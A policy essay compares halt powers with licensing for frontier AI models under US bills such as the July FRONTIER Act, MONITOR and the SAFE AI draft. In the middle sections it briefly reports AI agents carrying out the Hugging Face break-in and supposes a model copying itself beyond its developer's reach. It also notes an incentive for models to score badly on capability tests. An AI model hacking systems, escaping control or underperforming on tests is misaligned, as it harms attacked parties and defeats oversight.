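A power to halt models and a license requirement lead to different outcomes when safety tests are inconclusive. A regulator that must prove a model is dangerous before halting it can't stop the model, whereas a developer that must prove the model is safe to get a license can't release it. If tests gave clear answers, both powers would stop the same models.

Suppose developers finish 100 models, five of them dangerous. Tests correctly show that 38 are safe and two are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 60, three of which are dangerous. If two regulators both interpret these results honestly, the one with only a halt power stops two models and lets 98 through, including three dangerous ones. The one with a licensing power approves 38 and holds back the other 62, including 57 harmless ones.

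Which mistake is worse depends on the cost of delay and how much harm a dangerous model does. If each harmless model is delayed three months for further testing, at a cost of $2.5 billion in lost benefits, the 57 delays cost $142.5 billion. Licensing is worth that cost if each of the three dangerous models would do more than $47.5 billion in expected harm, or about 3,300 deaths at the Transportation Department's $14.2 million per life. A 1% chance of killing a million people exceeds that threshold, since it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect only moderate harm from AI tend to prefer a halt power, and why better tests would make the choice between the two powers matter less.

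Regulators often wait to act when they bear the burden of proving that a product is unsafe. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second plane crashed in March 2019, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later, after China and Europe had done so.

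No developer can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so in practice a developer seeking a license has to meet a stated standard of evidence. If that standard is low, licensing may stop fewer models than a halt power that an official can use on reasonable suspicion.

### The July FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's release or internal use, if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, the order could bar only certain users, or only use without a particular safeguard.

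The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The table shows the slowest path.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
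| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 224 | A full 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

A developer can speed this up by asking for a hearing at once. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

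Under the July bill, the Secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of fraud. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington compared that standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest, so the Secretary's burden of proof may be light. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer.

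If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing methods.

The government faces strict time limits. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the case. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the existing order expires, and the Secretary can issue another against the same activity only if the facts are materially different. The same applies if the Secretary forgets to renew a final order. A dangerous model could therefore go back on sale because an understaffed department missed a deadline. Congress could fix this by letting a court briefly extend an order when the department shows that it needs more time.

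### Courts and penalties

Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary makes it final, except on claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That exception might not help a developer that accepts that the statute is constitutional but believes the Secretary is punishing the company for criticizing the president. Such a developer could wait up to 45 days to see a judge.

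In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop coal mining immediately, without a prior hearing, when they found an imminent danger. But that law also let mine operators ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The July bill allows 30 days for a decision, and a month without sales could cost an AI developer billions of dollars. Letting developers ask a judge for temporary relief early on would make the bill fairer and easier to defend.

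Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. This test favors the government on technical facts, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would probably decide the meaning of "imminent" independently.

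Anyone who violates an order owes up to $10 million a day. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it might rationally pay the fine and keep violating the order. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because a person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order also works only if the developer can obey it. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The July FRONTIER Act contains no such duty. Throttling matters because hospitals and banks may depend on a model, and a sudden shutdown could itself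 cause serious harm.

### What "imminent" means

The emergency power depends on the word "imminent", which the July bill defines only as "present or impending". The definition gives no probability or time period.

The definition also applies "present" and "imminent" to the risk rather than the harm. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying, and anyone who did would need two years. Any deaths would be years away, but the risk exists now because the model is already on sale. Read literally, the definition makes almost every catastrophic risk from a released model "present", and "imminent" adds nothing.

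A developer would reply that Congress chose the word for a reason. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and refused to apply a broad statutory definition of the term to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob. A court could likewise require a harm that is close at hand, which would put the case of the graduate outside the power.

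These readings differ so much that the Secretary could not know in advance whether an order would be upheld. Congress could borrow a better definition from the Mine Act of 1977. Under that law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it, so the Secretary would have to judge whether ordinary measures would be too slow.

This matters in practice when a step is irreversible. Suppose the developer plans to publish the virus model's weights on Friday for anyone to download. After Friday, no one can recall the copies or add a safeguard that users can't remove. Under the Mine Act's approach, the danger is arguably imminent on Thursday, even if the first attack is two years away. If the developer instead offered the model only through its own website, it could still correct the problem next month, and the regulator should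 probably use a slower procedure.

How soon a harm might occur doesn't settle how likely it must be to justify an order. The word "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk may let a court weigh probability against severity, but a statute could explicitly require courts to do so. A 1% chance of a million deaths is a better reason for an order than a 50% chance of 60 deaths, because the expected toll is 10,000 rather than 30.

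### Whether an emergency order comes too late

Critics of halt powers argue that by the time the government can show that a catastrophe is imminent, it may no longer be able to prevent it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents began their attack on July 10, and the company's alarm went off on July 19. If they had been attacking a power grid, an emergency order effective as soon as the Secretary signed it would still have come more than a week after the attack began. An order is least effective against a model that has already copied itself to other people's computers, because the developer can no longer comply.

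The July bill is also weak against dangers that fall short of an emergency. It provides for fines for missing reports and the suspension of models, but it gives the Under Secretary few ways in between to make a developer fix a serious weakness that is less urgent. A power to order specific corrections would fill that gap and reduce the temptation to call every danger imminent.

Defenders reply that a high bar protects developers from arbitrary bans. A Secretary who could stop any model on a vague suspicion could stop one because its maker had donated to the opposing party. The bill's requirement for written findings and its short time limits make that harder. They also protect the public, since banning a model that would have sped up medical research would lead to avoidable deaths.

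This reply has merit, but an abuse of power is easier to undo than a global catastrophe. A company that loses three months of sales to an unjustified order can recover. A sensible law would keep strict rules on how long an order may last and who reviews it, while requiring less evidence for a short order when the harm it is meant to prevent would be irreversible. The July bill already does some of this by allowing provisional orders on a preliminary determination, but its unclear definition of "imminent" puts the benefit in doubt.

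### Other federal powers

The July bill makes the emergency order the only way for a federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any limit imposed on that ground by other means.

The sponsors may have wanted to prevent actions like the June 2026 export control directive against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The directive restricted one company's models under a law that Congress did not write for AI safety, without the hearing and time limits in the July bill. The Secretary could impose the same restriction through an emergency order, since an order may apply to particular categories of users.

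The clause might not have stopped the directive, though, because it covers only actions that rest wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. If the government said it wanted to keep a strategic technology from foreign rivals, a developer would have to prove that this was not the real reason. The clause also leaves officials free to use other laws against a catastrophic risk that is serious but not imminent, so it restricts them most when the danger is most urgent.

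The Secretary's exclusive authority could even hinder the police. Suppose a developer's AI agents are attacking a hospital and the FBI wants to seize the servers they run on. The developer could argue that only the Secretary may order the seizure, because it would limit the developer's internal use of the model in response to an imminent danger. A judge might well reject that argument, but a one-sentence exception for criminal investigations would avoid the dispute.

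Current White House arrangements are less formal. Reviews under the June executive order are voluntary. The order's binding directives are about defending the government's own computer systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues say the administration's approach in December amounted to approval before release. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

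Congress has passed no law that requires either. A developer may comply anyway because it sells to the government or fears another export directive. This informal approval has most of the drawbacks of a license but few of its protections, since the company may get no written reasons and has no obvious way to appeal. Developers who oppose a licensing statute should therefore compare it with the current informal system rather than with unrestricted release.

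### How the bills differ

By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to stop a model. The department would need to make a detailed case separate from an outside evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

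This design has a precedent in the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which must go to court to stop sales of a product it considers imminently hazardous. An independent judge is the best protection against a Secretary acting out of personal hostility, and Anthropic had more reason than most companies to want that protection after the June directive. In an emergency, judges can act within hours.

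But the draft also tells the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it does not mention the harm of not blocking the model. Courts normally weigh both when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Commerce could never set a standard for what counts as safe. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

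The bills that followed go in the other direction. Hashim and colleagues describe three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps private verifiers and sets no binding federal standards, so a regulator that wanted to block a model would have to explain what was wrong with it without being able to cite a rule.

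Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It relies on private verification organizations for the evaluations. Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that the law should require them everywhere.

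The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet safety standards written by the government, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In a statement from Jacobs's office, Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which sounds like it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the same statement describes the emergency power as a response to "serious and immediate danger", which would put the burden back on the government and may be even narrower than "imminent".

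| Text | What stops a model | Who evaluates it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act | The Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Blocks rules on three subjects |
| Leaked Anthropic draft, October | Commerce persuades a federal court | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Blocks frontier AI laws and suspensions |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | The government uses a power to block dangerous models | Private verifiers | Allows stronger laws |
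| MONITOR Act, December | The developer lacks approval | Private verifiers | Allows stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | The model fails a government standard, or the Secretary blocks it | Government staff inside the company | Allows stronger laws |

When a check applies matters as much as how strong it is. MONITOR requires approval before release, while the SAFE draft also has evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. The coalition led by ARI asked the Senate for the same thing in September. Requiring a license for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

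The SAFE draft would grant the strongest powers. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, government testing would begin around the end of 2028. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with the tests that CAISI already runs and adding harder ones later.

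### What licensing costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. For a model worth $10 billion a year to the public, each month of review costs the public about $830 million. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and an AI model might be obsolete by then. Delay can also make people less safe if the model would have helped defenders find software flaws before criminals did. Evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the wait by starting while the model is still in training, which is a good reason for the SAFE draft's arrangement.

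Developers update models frequently, and if every change needed a new license, they would postpone safety fixes along with new features. A licensing law needs to let developers tighten safeguards without approval and require approval only for changes that add significant capability or remove a protection.

Licensing also tends to favor large firms. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for US design approval. An AI license that cost $30 million in staff time and testing would add about 18% to the cost of a $170 million training run, but only 0.3% to the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year. When Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals out.

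The suspicion was reasonable, but few small companies can afford to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, and a law could exempt the rest. The regulator could also pay for a new entrant's first evaluation. It is harder to remove the advantage established companies get from knowing the officials and having helped write the tests.

To halt a model, the Secretary must make a finding and defend it, but an official who controls licenses can pressure or hurt a company simply by leaving its application undecided. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for decisions.

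Legislators who set a deadline for reviewing a model also have to decide what happens if the evaluator or the regulator misses it. They could let the model go ahead. American drug law worked that way from 1938 until 1962. A company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still asking questions when doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

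Allowing release whenever the regulator misses its deadline would be even riskier for an AI office with a few dozen staff. A developer could submit several models at once, or thousands of pages of evidence in the last week, and wait for the deadline to pass. But if a missed deadline means refusal, a regulator with no budget could ban AI development without deciding to. Congress could avoid both results by letting the developer ask a court to order a decision within a few weeks. Release by default may be acceptable for a modest update to a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if problems appear, but it makes little sense for published weights, which can't be recalled.

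Deadlines create another problem even when regulators meet them. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of the data. Reviewers may approve doubtful cases to avoid missing the deadline. An AI regulator could reduce this effect if it were allowed to extend a review once and had to publish its reasons.

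### Limits on the pace of development

Halting and licensing both apply to one model at a time, but the SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast models improve. Hashim and colleagues quote wording that would let CAISI make a developer "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

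Inputs such as chips are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting them may not slow progress. Suppose a developer's effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, because it uses three times as much computing and better algorithms make that computing three times as productive. If AI researchers then raise the yearly gain from algorithms to 27-fold, effective computing power grows 81-fold. That is two years' normal growth in one, and the developer has still complied with a limit that lets its use of chips triple each year.

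A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but a developer may learn that its model exceeds the limit only after training it. The regulator could require developers to pause for testing at set points during training, so that they can stop before the model's capabilities grow too much. Someone would have to choose the tests, and developers would have a reason to want their models to score badly on them.

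The rule on human oversight may be the most useful. It doesn't require a forecast, and evaluators inside the company could check whether people really read and approve the important changes. It would slow research, which is part of its purpose.

A regulator can enforce limits on inputs more easily if it also sees who buys chips and rents computing power. S. 5616, a bill in the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and provided for oversight of frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing (text at GovInfo).

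The main objection to any limit on pace is that foreign developers would keep going. Many people in the industry seem to accept that a limit would have to be international. According to Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement requested the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. A domestic limit would still let American companies slow down without losing ground to one another.

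California may act first. On December 7, 2026, state lawmakers introduced bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium is simpler than a limit on growth, but it depends even more on how the law defines self-improvement.

A state also has limited reach. Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, but they could move automated research to staff and data centers elsewhere. Federal law could displace the package too. The July FRONTIER Act would block states from requiring developers to get "approval" related to catastrophic risk before developing or releasing a model. That would rule out a state license, but California could argue that a moratorium survives because it involves no approval. The leaked Anthropic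 draft would weaken that argument by barring states from suspending models over catastrophic risk.
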